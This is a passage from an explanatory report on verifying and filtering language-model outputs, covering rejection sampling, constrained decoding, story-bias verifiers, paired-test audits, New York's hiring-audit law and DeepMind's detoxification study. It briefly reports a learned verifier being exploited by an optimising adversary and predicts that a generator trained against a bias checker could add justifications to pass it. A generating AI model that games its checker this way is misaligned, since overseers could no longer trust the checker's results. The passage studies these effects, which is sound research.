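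The same limit applies to correct answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which tested models with many attempts at each problem, found that for some problems 1% or fewer of a model's answers were right. At 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for methods that only draw outputs and score them. Even with extra computing time, the best result any such method can guarantee is limited by how much probability the generator gives to good outputs and by how accurate the scores are.

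### Checking word by word

Generating a whole output only to discard it is wasteful, so many systems check the text as the model writes it. At each step, the software blocks every token that would make a valid output impossible, and the model samples from the rest in proportion to their probabilities. This method, called *constrained decoding*, is a common way to make a model produce valid code or data in a fixed format.

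Checking partial outputs can greatly reduce the number of calls to the generator. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generator that writes random strings of zeros and ones when the only valid string is all zeros. For a string of 20 digits, rejection sampling needs on average about 21 million calls, while checking each digit as it appears needs 40.

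But the outputs no longer follow the formula for q. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with strings of five binary digits, again written at random. A string is valid if it starts with 1 or if it is 00000. Rejection sampling gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17. With digit-by-digit checking, the model still starts with 0 half of the time, because a valid string can start that way. The other four digits must then be 0 as well. So 00000 comes out half of the time, and each of the other 16 valid strings has a probability of 1/32.

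In general, let zᵢ be the share of the model's probability at step i that falls on permitted tokens. The probability of a valid output with m tokens becomes

q(y) = p(y) / (z₁ × z₂ × … × zₘ)

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. Filtering divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, a, so their relative odds don't change. Constrained decoding divides each probability by a different product, and the outputs that gain most are those that share a beginning with likely but invalid outputs.

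*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) reports a code-completion example in which the program needed a function to calculate the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0. The model's first choice, with a probability of 57.44%, was `matrix_rank`, an old name that no longer works in that version. Its second choice, at 19.21%, was the correct new name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gave 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else.

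Filtering whole answers would have left the correct name 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`, but with constrained decoding the model produced `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time and the correct name 20.12%. The software allowed the token "matrix" because several working functions start with it. After the model wrote "matrix", the software blocked "rank", and "power" was the most likely permitted ending.

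The same thing could happen to people in stories. Suppose a model fills in a character's job with a probability of 60% for "surgeon", 39% for "doctor" and 1% for "surgical nurse" (these figures are also invented), but the form accepts only the last two. Filtering would produce 97.5% doctors. If "surgeon" and "surgical nurse" both start with the token "surg", constrained decoding would produce 61% surgical nurses, because the checker would force every "surg" to continue as "surgical nurse" and so create a skew that the generator didn't have.

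Sometimes the distortion helps. In the earlier surgeon example, suppose each story establishes the surgeon's gender before it reaches any sexist line. A perfect word-by-word checker would then steer the story away from the line instead of discarding the whole story, so women's share would stay at 10%. A perfect filter on whole stories would lower it to 8.6%.

The distortion isn't always large. Botta and colleagues give another example with random strings, where only the string made up entirely of ones is invalid. Even a perfect checker distorts the odds in this case, but it only makes one string twice as likely as each of the others. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that applying constraints to a model's final answer generally improves performance by removing invalid answers and shifting probability to valid ones. This is compatible with the distortion because most users care more about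 getting a valid answer than about the relative odds of the valid ones.

Several methods bring the outputs closer to the correct distribution. Li and colleagues let the software go back and change an earlier token when most of the probability after it falls on invalid continuations. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) records beginnings that led to invalid outputs so that the sampler never repeats them, and its outputs follow the filtered distribution exactly. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. On average, their main versions reduced divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five compared with plain constrained decoding, and took at most 25% longer.

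"Correct" here means faithful to the generator. These methods remove the skew that the checking introduced and restore whatever skew the generator already had.

### How many accepted outputs are good

Verifiers make mistakes in both directions. Let g be the share of the generator's outputs that are good, t the chance that the verifier accepts a good output (the true acceptance rate), and f the chance that it accepts a bad one (the false acceptance rate). Out of all draws, a fraction gt are good and accepted, and a fraction (1 − g)f are bad and accepted. So the good share of what gets through is

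gt / (gt + (1 − g)f)

This is the formula for q again, with the outputs grouped into good and bad. The table uses t = 0.95 and f = 0.2.

| Good share before | Good share after | Average draws per accepted output |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 5% | 4.8 |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. It multiplies the odds of good to bad outputs by t/f, which is 4.75 here, so the final odds depend on the starting odds. Starting odds of 9 to 1 become about 43 to 1, while starting odds of 1 to 4 become only about 1.2 to 1.

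Drawing more outputs doesn't help once the verifier has accepted one. According to Iyengar's formula, the chance of ending up with a good output after at most N draws is the share of accepted outputs that are good, given above, multiplied by 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ, the chance that the verifier has accepted anything. Increasing N brings the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change the first.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define the *verifier gain* as the share of good outputs after filtering minus the share before it. They compared predicted gains with the results of real rejection sampling for 144 pairings of a generator model with a verifier model, some of which used the same model in both roles. The predictions were more accurate with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three, as expected, because the formula assumes unlimited attempts. In the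 table, the verifier raises the share of good outputs by 34 points, to 54%, when the generator starts at 20%, and by 8 points, to 98%, when it starts at 90%.

Drawing more samples in best-of-n changes the quality of the result and can make it worse. Huang and colleagues had models answer school-level maths problems and used a learned reward model to pick the best of n answers. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, and a rare bad answer that the verifier overrates can come close to that limit.

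Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more optimistic. They measure success by how often people would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one, and they prove that, by this measure, best-of-n is close to the best possible method if n is well chosen. As a simple safeguard, they also propose choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction 1/M of the draws, which keeps the cap at around M however many outputs the generator writes.

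Using a single average for g in the formula can overstate the share of good answers when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose that g is 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the other half. With the average of 0.55, the formula gives 85% good answers among those accepted. But if the system redraws until every prompt has an accepted answer, the correct figure is 76%, the average of 98% for the easier prompts and 54% for the harder ones. The 85% is correct only if the system drops rejected answers without redrawing, and then 71% of the remaining answers are to the easier prompts.

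Iyengar gives a real example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 competition maths problems. On average, 27% of the model's attempts at a problem were correct. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

With many more attempts, 98% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the samples. But a majority vote was right only about 43% of the time. It chooses the most common answer, so it can't pick out a correct one that the generator rarely produces.

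This matters for thin coverage, where a model serves some groups worse than others. If 90% of the answers to questions in one dialect are good and only 20% in another, the verifier in the table raises those shares to 98% and 54%, which still leaves a large gap. This assumes the verifier is equally accurate for both groups, but measured verifier errors are rarely that even.

The formula doesn't work for skewed associations, because it requires a definition of "good" that applies to one output at a time. Each of the harmless surgeon stories is good by itself, so g is 1 and the good share after filtering is 100%, even though more than 90% of the surgeons are still men.

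### When verification is enough

If a verifier never accepts a bad output, f is zero and the good share becomes gt/gt, which is 1. This holds no matter how bad the generator is, as long as it sometimes produces a good output that the verifier accepts.

The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step against fixed logical rules. If one attempt in a thousand is a valid proof, finding one takes a thousand attempts on average, but that proof is as sound as one found on the first attempt.

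Botta and colleagues distinguish between producing one output that satisfies a constraint and producing outputs in the right proportions. Only the first matters for a proof, because one valid proof is enough. A model might try induction in 95% of its attempts and hardly ever look for a counterexample. This skew might keep the model from ever finding some proofs, but it doesn't make an accepted proof any less valid, and neither does the distortion from word-by-word checking.

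Rejecting good outputs does less harm here as well. If the verifier rejects some valid proofs, t is lower and the search takes longer, but every proof it accepts is still valid. Rule-based checkers for maths answers come close to this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that they reject some correct answers, but that at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct.

An exact verifier also remains reliable under heavy optimization. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares an adversary that optimizes against a sound verifier with one that optimizes against a fixed, learned verifier. The adversary facing the sound verifier reached a score of 0.869, while the one facing the learned verifier began exploiting its errors within about 15 steps and stayed at 0.178.

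Few tests are exact in this sense. A test suite for code runs the program on only some inputs, so a faulty program can pass. Even Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person still has to make sure that the statement means what they intended.

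## Checking single outputs and checking whole batches

No tool can check a story for bias the way Lean checks a proof. Somebody has to decide what makes a story biased, and then find or train a verifier that can recognize it.

### A verifier for single stories

In 2026 the blogger tinuademargaret, in *The Bias That Lives in the Draft*, trained a small language model to do this. Under the blogger's definition, a story is biased if its narration treats characters differently in a way that follows a stereotype and nothing in the story justifies the difference. A story such as *To Kill a Mockingbird* can depict racism without being biased in this sense, so the verifier does not have to reject it.

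In one training story, a retired investigator named Dorothy and a police officer named Tom look into a series of thefts. Tom searches the crime scenes, suggests a lead and solves the case, while Dorothy follows him, notes his observations and hesitates. Nothing in the story explains why she is passive. In the matching fair version, they solve the case together.

All the stories were synthetic and came in pairs like this, with a fair version and a version with one targeted edit. Some edits gave one character all the initiative or undercut someone's expertise. Others excused one person's mistake but not another's, described one character by skill and another by looks, or sidelined someone "for their own good". The training set had about 500 examples covering gender, age, race and ethnicity, and class. A language model checked the labels.

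At first the verifier read both versions and picked the more biased one. That task was too easy because the verifier could choose correctly by detecting which story contained an edit, without learning what made the edit biased. tinuademargaret then switched to one story at a time. The verifier writes a rationale that points to particular moments in the story, then answers yes or no. Its score comes from comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the rationale.

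The main test used new stories from the same process. A subtle set contained biases as small as one extra hesitation or one unearned adjective. Another set, the hard negatives, had about two dozen stories in which the characters differ for a good reason, such as a senior engineer who leads because she knows the old system. None of these stories is biased, so the set shows whether a verifier has learned to treat every difference as bias.

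| | Biased stories caught | Fair stories cleared | Hard negatives cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, answering directly | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model, reasoning first | 100% | 24% | 21% |
| Larger judge from another model family, reasoning first | 78% | 43% | 62.5% |

Without special training, the base model missed more than half of the biased stories when it answered directly, and flagged almost every story as biased when it reasoned first. Larger judges that answered directly also missed too many biased stories, while the larger judge in the table flagged too many unbiased ones.

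The trained specialist scored 90% to 94% on new stories from the same process, including the subtle ones. But those scores overstate its ability. The same process produced the training stories, the test stories and the labels, so the specialist could have learned to detect the edits. It had also seen 500 examples, while the judges had a single sentence of instructions.

The fairer test used 52 stories from outside that process, half of them biased. A model from a different family had adapted some from existing bias tests, and tinuademargaret wrote the others by hand. The specialist cleared all the straightforwardly fair stories and 81.8% of the hard negatives. The strongest judge also cleared 81.8% of the hard negatives, did slightly better overall and caught more of the biased stories. (The 81.8% appears to be 9 out of 11, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 98%.)

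The specialist and the judge made different mistakes. The specialist sometimes objected when one character did better for a good reason, such as when a candidate got the job because she had brought a working prototype. It also caught only half of the stories that excused one person's mistake and condemned another's. The judge tended to object when a story merely mentioned someone's age or chronic pain.

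The experiment is small, and one person chose the definition and wrote or commissioned all the stories. But it suggests that a small model can learn to screen stories for this kind of bias, including stories from other sources. There is no good evidence that the small model does this better than a larger one.

### When every story is justified

Suppose a manager in one story double-checks Aisha's report because she has swapped some of the figures. The manager is responding to her work, so a verifier should label the story "not biased". A verifier that flagged every story in which a woman makes a mistake would produce too many false positives to be useful.

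Now suppose the same generator writes hundreds of stories about offices, and a woman makes the mistake in nearly all of them. Each story gives a good reason for doubting her, so each passes. But the generator made up that reason. Aisha's error justifies the manager's suspicion within the story, and it also adds one more case to the pattern.

tinuademargaret concludes that a verifier that judges single stories perfectly could approve every output of a generator that is as skewed as possible. This follows directly from the filtering formula, since a filter that accepts everything leaves the distribution as it was.

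The conclusion is about what can happen, but a real generator would also write some stories that fail the check. In an invented example, 1,000 stories each contain one character who makes a serious mistake, and 700 of these characters are women and 300 are men. The narration is unfair in 30% of the stories about women and 10% of those about men. A perfect single-story filter would leave 490 women and 270 men, reducing women's share from 70% to 64%. This small improvement would occur only because unfair narration happened to be more common in the stories about women.

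Training the generator against the verifier could remove even that benefit. A generator can raise its score by having women make fewer of the mistakes, or by keeping the same characters and adding a justification to each story. If it added a justification to all 210 unfair stories about women and all 30 about men, every story would pass and women's share would return to 70%.

tinuademargaret predicts that something like this would happen, and proposes an experiment to check. Researchers would use the specialist to rerank a generator's stories or to train the generator, and confirm that biased stories became rarer. Then they would count who makes the mistakes, who follows and who gets described by their looks. The blogger did not run this test, so the claim that training would preserve or worsen the skew is still a prediction.

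The specialist would also need changes before anyone could train with it. Nearly all of its probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, even when it is wrong, so a slightly better story would get almost the same score. One solution is to use the raw score that the specialist computes before converting it to a probability.

Checking single stories is still useful because a reader who sees only one story gets the full effect of any stereotype in it, however balanced the generator's other stories are. A publisher also can't tell from a count across 1,000 stories which ones to rewrite.

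### Counting without looking at the prompt

An alternative to checking single outputs is a *batch audit*, which measures a property of many outputs together, such as the share given to each group. But a careless count can make the opposite error and indicate bias where the generator only did what someone asked.

Suppose one generator receives 100 requests for a story about racial profiling in a shop and makes the suspected customer a person of color every time. A second generator receives 100 requests for a story about an ordinary day in a shop, but every story it writes also includes a suspected customer, who is always a person of color. The first generator has followed its instructions and the second has a serious bias, yet counting the stories in which the suspected customer is a person of color gives 100 out of 100 for both.

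tinuademargaret compares this to image generators whose developers added demographic variety to every request, including requests for a German soldier of the 1940s. The results were historically absurd. Their developers had wanted a better mix overall and applied it to prompts that already determined who should be in the picture.

An audit can avoid this error by comparing shares separately for each kind of prompt, p(g | c) in the notation used earlier, instead of pooling all prompts into one p(g). Someone still has to decide how much each prompt implies. For example, "a nurse in a Victorian hospital" implies something about gender, while "a nurse" arguably doesn't.

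### Changing only the demographic cue

When a prompt describes a person, an auditor can control for the rest of the prompt more neatly with a *paired test*. The auditor writes two versions of the prompt that differ only in a demographic cue, such as a name, and compares the outputs. Any consistent difference must come from the cue, because everything else is the same.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used paired tests on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model read the transcript of an invented emergency call and gave it one of five priority levels from a system that American dispatchers use. Level 1 means no officer needs to go, level 4 means officers should go immediately, and level 5 is for rare dangers that need specialists.

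There were 15 pairs of calls, five for each kind of cue. In the religion pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other had no such cue. In the race pairs, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. The gender pairs swapped a man for a woman. With both versions, 11 models, English and Mandarin, and 30 repetitions, that made 19,800 classifications. The measure for each pair was

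Δ = average priority in version A − average priority in version B

where version A contains the religious or racial cue, or the woman.

In one call, a man leaves a backpack in a subway station and walks away quickly. With the Muslim cue, nine of the 11 models gave the English call a higher priority, and the average rise was 0.385 levels. In another call, a man with a backpack has been standing near a monument for half an hour. The same kind of cue lowered the average priority of this call by 0.233 levels, mainly because of a few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the priority by 1.667 levels.

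Differences with opposite signs partly cancel when an audit averages them. The average of +0.385 and −0.233 is less than +0.08, so an audit that reported only this average would find almost no difference. Guey and colleagues therefore averaged the sizes of the differences and ignored their signs, which gave 0.193 levels for religion, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. But this method also keeps chance differences from cancelling, so even an unbiased model would usually score above zero.

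Some results contradicted the stereotype. When a caller reported that a man had followed her home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.220 levels in English. Safety training may have overcorrected the models here, but the audit results aren't enough to tell.

The cues made almost no difference in six calls about violence in progress, such as stabbings and hostage-takings. The average size of the difference was 0.015 levels in those calls and 0.207 in the other nine, where the right priority was debatable. Of the 330 combinations of model, call and language, 34 had a difference of at least half a level, all in the debatable calls. An agency that tested the 11 models only on clear emergencies would probably have passed them all.

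Testing in only one language could also mislead an agency. The overall averages were similar in English (0.133) and Mandarin (0.128). But gender differences were about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154 versus 0.079), and race differences were about twice as large in English (0.109 versus 0.055).

The figure of 19,800 makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The researchers used settings that make a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so the 30 repetitions differed only in the caller's opening and closing phrases, with ten pairs of phrases used three times each. The significance tests treat the repetitions as independent evidence, but they mostly aren't. Each result also depends on the wording of a single call.

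The race and religion pairs have another weakness. "A Black man" is more specific than "a man", and the added detail might change the priority whatever the race. A third version with "a white man" would separate the effect of race from the effect of the added detail. Many of the calls also have no agreed priority, so the audit shows that the cue changed the answer but not which answer was right.

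Paired tests work only if the prompt contains a cue that the auditor can change, such as a name. They can reveal whether a model writes differently about Juan and John. If the prompt just says "surgeon" and the model chooses the gender, the auditor has to go back to counting genders across many outputs.

### How many outputs an audit needs

Suppose that the reference distribution is equal shares, and an auditor wants to detect a generator that writes about women 45% of the time. The usual standards are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true share is 50%, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the skew if the true share is 45%. For a target share p₀ and a true share p₁, the number of outputs needed is approximately

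n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.45, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring that gives about 780.

| True share of women | Outputs needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 190 |
| 45% | 780 |
| 49% | 19,600 |

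Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed to detect it. An auditor with only 100 outputs would detect a true share of 45% about one time in seven, so passing a small audit is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

The figure of 780 outputs applies when the auditor compares one set of outputs with a fixed target. If the auditor is comparing two sets and has to estimate both shares, telling 45% from 50% takes about 1,565 outputs in each set. Pairing outputs by prompt can greatly reduce this number. If the two versions of a prompt lead to different yes-or-no answers in only 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the same five-point gap, because most of the variation between prompts cancels out.

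Checking each kind of prompt separately requires many outputs. An audit of 50 occupations needs 50 × 780 = 39,000 stories to detect a five-point skew in each. Even if the generator had no skew, two or three of the 50 tests would raise a false alarm. The auditor can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but that takes even more stories.

A developer can collect this many outputs, but that is unrealistic for most users. Someone who asks for three stories about surgeons and gets three men has learned almost nothing about the model, since that would happen one time in eight even if it made surgeons male and female equally often.

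### Rejecting outputs to reach a chosen share

Once an auditor has measured a skew, a developer can correct it without touching the generator. Let p(g) be a group's current share of the outputs and r(g) its target share. The rule is to accept an output about group g with probability

A(g) = r(g) / (M × p(g))

where M is the largest value of r(g)/p(g) for any group. This makes the accepted shares exactly r(g), and the acceptance rate is 1/M.

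Raising the share of surgeon stories about women from 10% to 50% gives M = 0.5/0.1 = 5. The software keeps every story about a woman and uses a random number generator to keep each story about a man with probability 1/9. Out of 1,000 drafts, it keeps all 100 stories about women and roughly 100 of the 900 about men. That is five drafts for every story kept, which matches the minimum worked out earlier.

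The rule is applied to one story at a time, yet it corrects the distribution. tinuademargaret writes that a per-story verifier can't do this however good it becomes, and that is true of a verifier that judges each story on its merits. This rule works because someone first measured the shares and put them into the formula. It also rejects about 800 stories that may have had nothing wrong with them.

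It also depends on measuring the share of women accurately. If the developer thinks the share is 10% but it is really 12%, 55% of the accepted stories will be about women. If it is really 8%, the figure will be 44%. Estimating a 10% share to within two percentage points takes about 860 outputs, and the developer has to repeat the measurement whenever the model or the mix of prompts changes.

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could carry out the accept-or-reject step itself. They first asked four models to output 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise, making 100 separate requests at each whole percentage from 0% to 100%. The models did this poorly, and Llama 3.1's frequencies were about 20 points from the target, averaged over four wordings of the prompt. But when given 100 flips from a random number generator, Llama 3.1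 was good at judging which probability could have produced them.

In the second version, software flipped a fair coin. The prompt contained the target probability, the result of the flip and a statement that the coin was fair, and the model had to accept or reject the result. Llama 3.1's average error fell from 20 points to 6. Chance alone would produce an error of about 3 points with 100 samples, so most of the bias was gone. The other three models improved too.

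This is odd because accepting with a given probability is itself a kind of coin flip. Part of the improvement came from the wording. When the researchers used the accept-or-reject prompt but always offered the model a 1, so that the software's coin added no randomness, the average error was about 12 points. The rest seems to come from the procedure. Careful arithmetic doesn't seem to explain it, since the model often got the acceptance formula wrong, and instructions to calculate M properly made the results slightly worse.

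They also prove a limit on the damage from a biased accept step. If each acceptance probability is wrong by at most c, the final share is wrong by at most

Mc / (1 − Mc)

With M = 5 and c = 0.02, that is 11 points. The coin experiment was an easy case because moving a fair coin to any other probability needs an M of at most 2. Xiao and colleagues prove that the procedure beats asking the model directly only under certain conditions, which the surgeon example doesn't meet. A developer who needs to correct a large skew should use a random number generator for the accept step, which makes c zero.

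Software can often avoid rejecting drafts by choosing the surgeon's gender at random and adding it to the prompt, which takes only one draft per story. Rejection is more useful when the developer can't ask for the missing property, or when asking changes the rest of the story.

### New York City's hiring rule

New York City requires a yearly batch audit, done by an independent auditor, of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The law covers many kinds of software besides language models, and the audits test decisions or scores.

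The auditor calculates the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. This is the threshold in the *four-fifths rule*, a federal rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

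With so few applicants, the ratio is weak evidence. A gap of at least that size would occur about 16% of the time even if the tool had no tendency to favor either group. The city sets no standard of statistical significance and lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires an audit but no particular action based on the results. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.3 can therefore satisfy the law, although the employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

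For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison misses differences elsewhere in the range. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But the top 10% could still all be men, and an employer who interviews only them would interview no women.

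The published audits also have more basic problems. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In 83% of the reports or audits they examined, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to whichever group was under examination, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. If they had the same mix as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

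Auditors can use test data when there isn't enough real data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate. Such audits seem to reveal little, if anything, about the tool. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies, so a published audit may contain little about the employer's own hiring.

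Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's system "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's helpline to test its handling of complaints, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they are unlikely to deter companies if the city doesn't follow up on violations.

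The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, carries out audits under the law.) The city declined to look for violations nobody had complained about or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller's staff had found. It said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

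The law remains in force, and enforcement may be getting tougher. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reported in November that the department had more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

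Better enforcement wouldn't show why selection rates differ. Suppose a tool selects 50% of both male and female applicants for one job and 10% of both for another. If 800 men and 200 women apply for the first job, and 200 men and 800 women apply for the second, the tool selects 420 of the 1,000 men and 180 of the 1,000 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.43, even though women were selected at the same rate as men for each job. Pooling different jobs, which the law's rules allow auditors to do, is the same mistake as counting characters without looking at the prompt.

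A good impact ratio can be just as misleading. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that equal impact ratios don't establish that a tool assesses qualifications accurately or treats individuals fairly. A tool could reject the best women and accept weaker ones, and still select men and women at the same rate. The impact ratio can't detect this because it requires no information about who would have been good at the job, which is also partly why it is popular.

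The ratio also doesn't identify which applicants the tool treated unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes running a version of the paired test on each decision and sending it to a human reviewer if the difference exceeds a threshold. Someone still has to set that threshold low enough to catch harm but high enough that reviewers don't receive too many sound decisions. In the paper's own tests, a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another.

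## How much output filters reduce and what they distort

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a 2021 DeepMind study, measures the effects of an output filter in unusual detail. It covers toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The researchers left aside biases that appear only across many samples, so their main results concern a fault that a verifier can find in a single output. But they also measured how filtering affected text about different groups, and those results bear on distributional bias.

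### The DeepMind experiment

The generator was a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The verifier was a separate classifier that the researchers had trained on online comments. For each output, the generator produced up to four drafts. The software kept the first one with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed.

The researchers scored the results with a different classifier, Google's Perspective API, because a filter will look good if its own classifier is used to evaluate it. They gave the generator 100,000 openings from web text, had it continue each one 25 times, and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. They also tested the generator with no opening.

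| Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Filtered training data | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The chance that a single continuation is toxic is much lower. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally risky, 44% would correspond to about 2.3% per continuation and 5% to about 0.2%, an elevenfold reduction. For toxic prompts, the same calculation gives 7.8% and 1.5%, only a fivefold reduction. These figures are rough because prompts vary in risk.

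Some toxicity remained, likely for two reasons. On some prompts all four drafts may have been toxic, since drawing four drafts instead of one makes a rare clean continuation at most four times as likely to appear. The two classifiers also disagreed about some texts, so the filter sometimes passed text that Perspective then flagged.

For the third row of the table, the researchers removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.05 and trained a new model on the remaining 22%. This method had an advantage because they used the same classifier to select the data and score the results, but the output filter still beat it in all three columns. Removing the documents also weakened the model, which predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

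Human raters agreed that the filters reduced toxicity, and they saw little change in grammar or coherence. But after the strongest filtering, they rated most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 as harmless. One, a description of a beer, scored 0.90. Five of the seven examples listed in the paper contain a word like "spiciness" or "spiccato", which starts with the letters of an ethnic slur, and this may have caused the high scores. So the smallest numbers in the table probably reflect mistakes by Perspective as much as mistakes by the generator.

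### Side effects of filtering the training data

The clearest side effects in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* come from filtering the training data, not the outputs.

The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that Perspective flagged as toxic, compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. After the strictest training-data filter, the share of flagged continuations containing "gay" rose to 30.2%, and the share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. These shares rose partly because false alarms make up more of the flagged text as real toxicity becomes rarer. When one of the researchers read 50 continuations, 32% seemed to be false alarms, 34% were toxic and the rest were unclear.

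Filtering the training data also introduced a new skew by making the model worse at predicting text about some groups. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss per token on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on that text the most.

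Filtering widened an existing gap in loss between dialects. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English (perplexities of about 250 and 120). Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on African American English. Perspective gave 27.9% of the African American English tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets, so a filter based on it would tend to remove a larger share of the African American English text, which was already scarce in the data.

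The same tweets also served as prompts. According to Perspective, the filtered model was still more likely to write something toxic after a tweet in African American English (22% versus 14%). But human raters' average toxicity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.02 and 0.04, too close to tell apart with 100 samples each. The gap in Perspective's scores therefore seems to come from the classifier.

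### Why average loss can hide a blocked subject

The output filter seemed to affect groups much more evenly. The researchers calculated that choosing the best of four drafts would raise the model's loss by between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group, including male and female actors and four ethnic groups. But they warn against reading this as evidence of fairness because, as mentioned earlier, a filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε can't raise the loss per token on a document of m tokens by more than ln(1/ε)/m. This bound follows from the filtering formula. The acceptance rate a is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make a probability smaller, and q(y) is therefore at least ε p(y).

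One example in the paper is a classifier that flags every text that mentions a female actor. Such texts would almost disappear from the output, but the loss on a long article about an actress would hardly change. Making the filter much harsher also has little effect, since lowering ε from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million only doubles the bound.

The bound is looser for short texts, so some of the study's other figures can be used to estimate the share of sentences blocked. With the filter's threshold at 0.01 and ε at one in 100 million, the loss rose by up to 0.21 on sentences about Asian Americans and European Americans, and by up to 0.30 on sentences about female actors and Hispanic Americans. A blocked sentence of m tokens adds 18.4/m to its own loss per token. If the sentences average 30 tokens, which is a guess, the filter would block up to about 34% of sentences about the first two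 groups and 49% of those about the other two.

These are ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so that would be a very strict filter. The filter was less strict in the main experiment because the software stopped after four drafts and returned the least toxic one if none passed. A developer who enforced the threshold without that limit could remove a lot of harmless text and see only a small change in the loss.

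### Overt hate and subtle bias today

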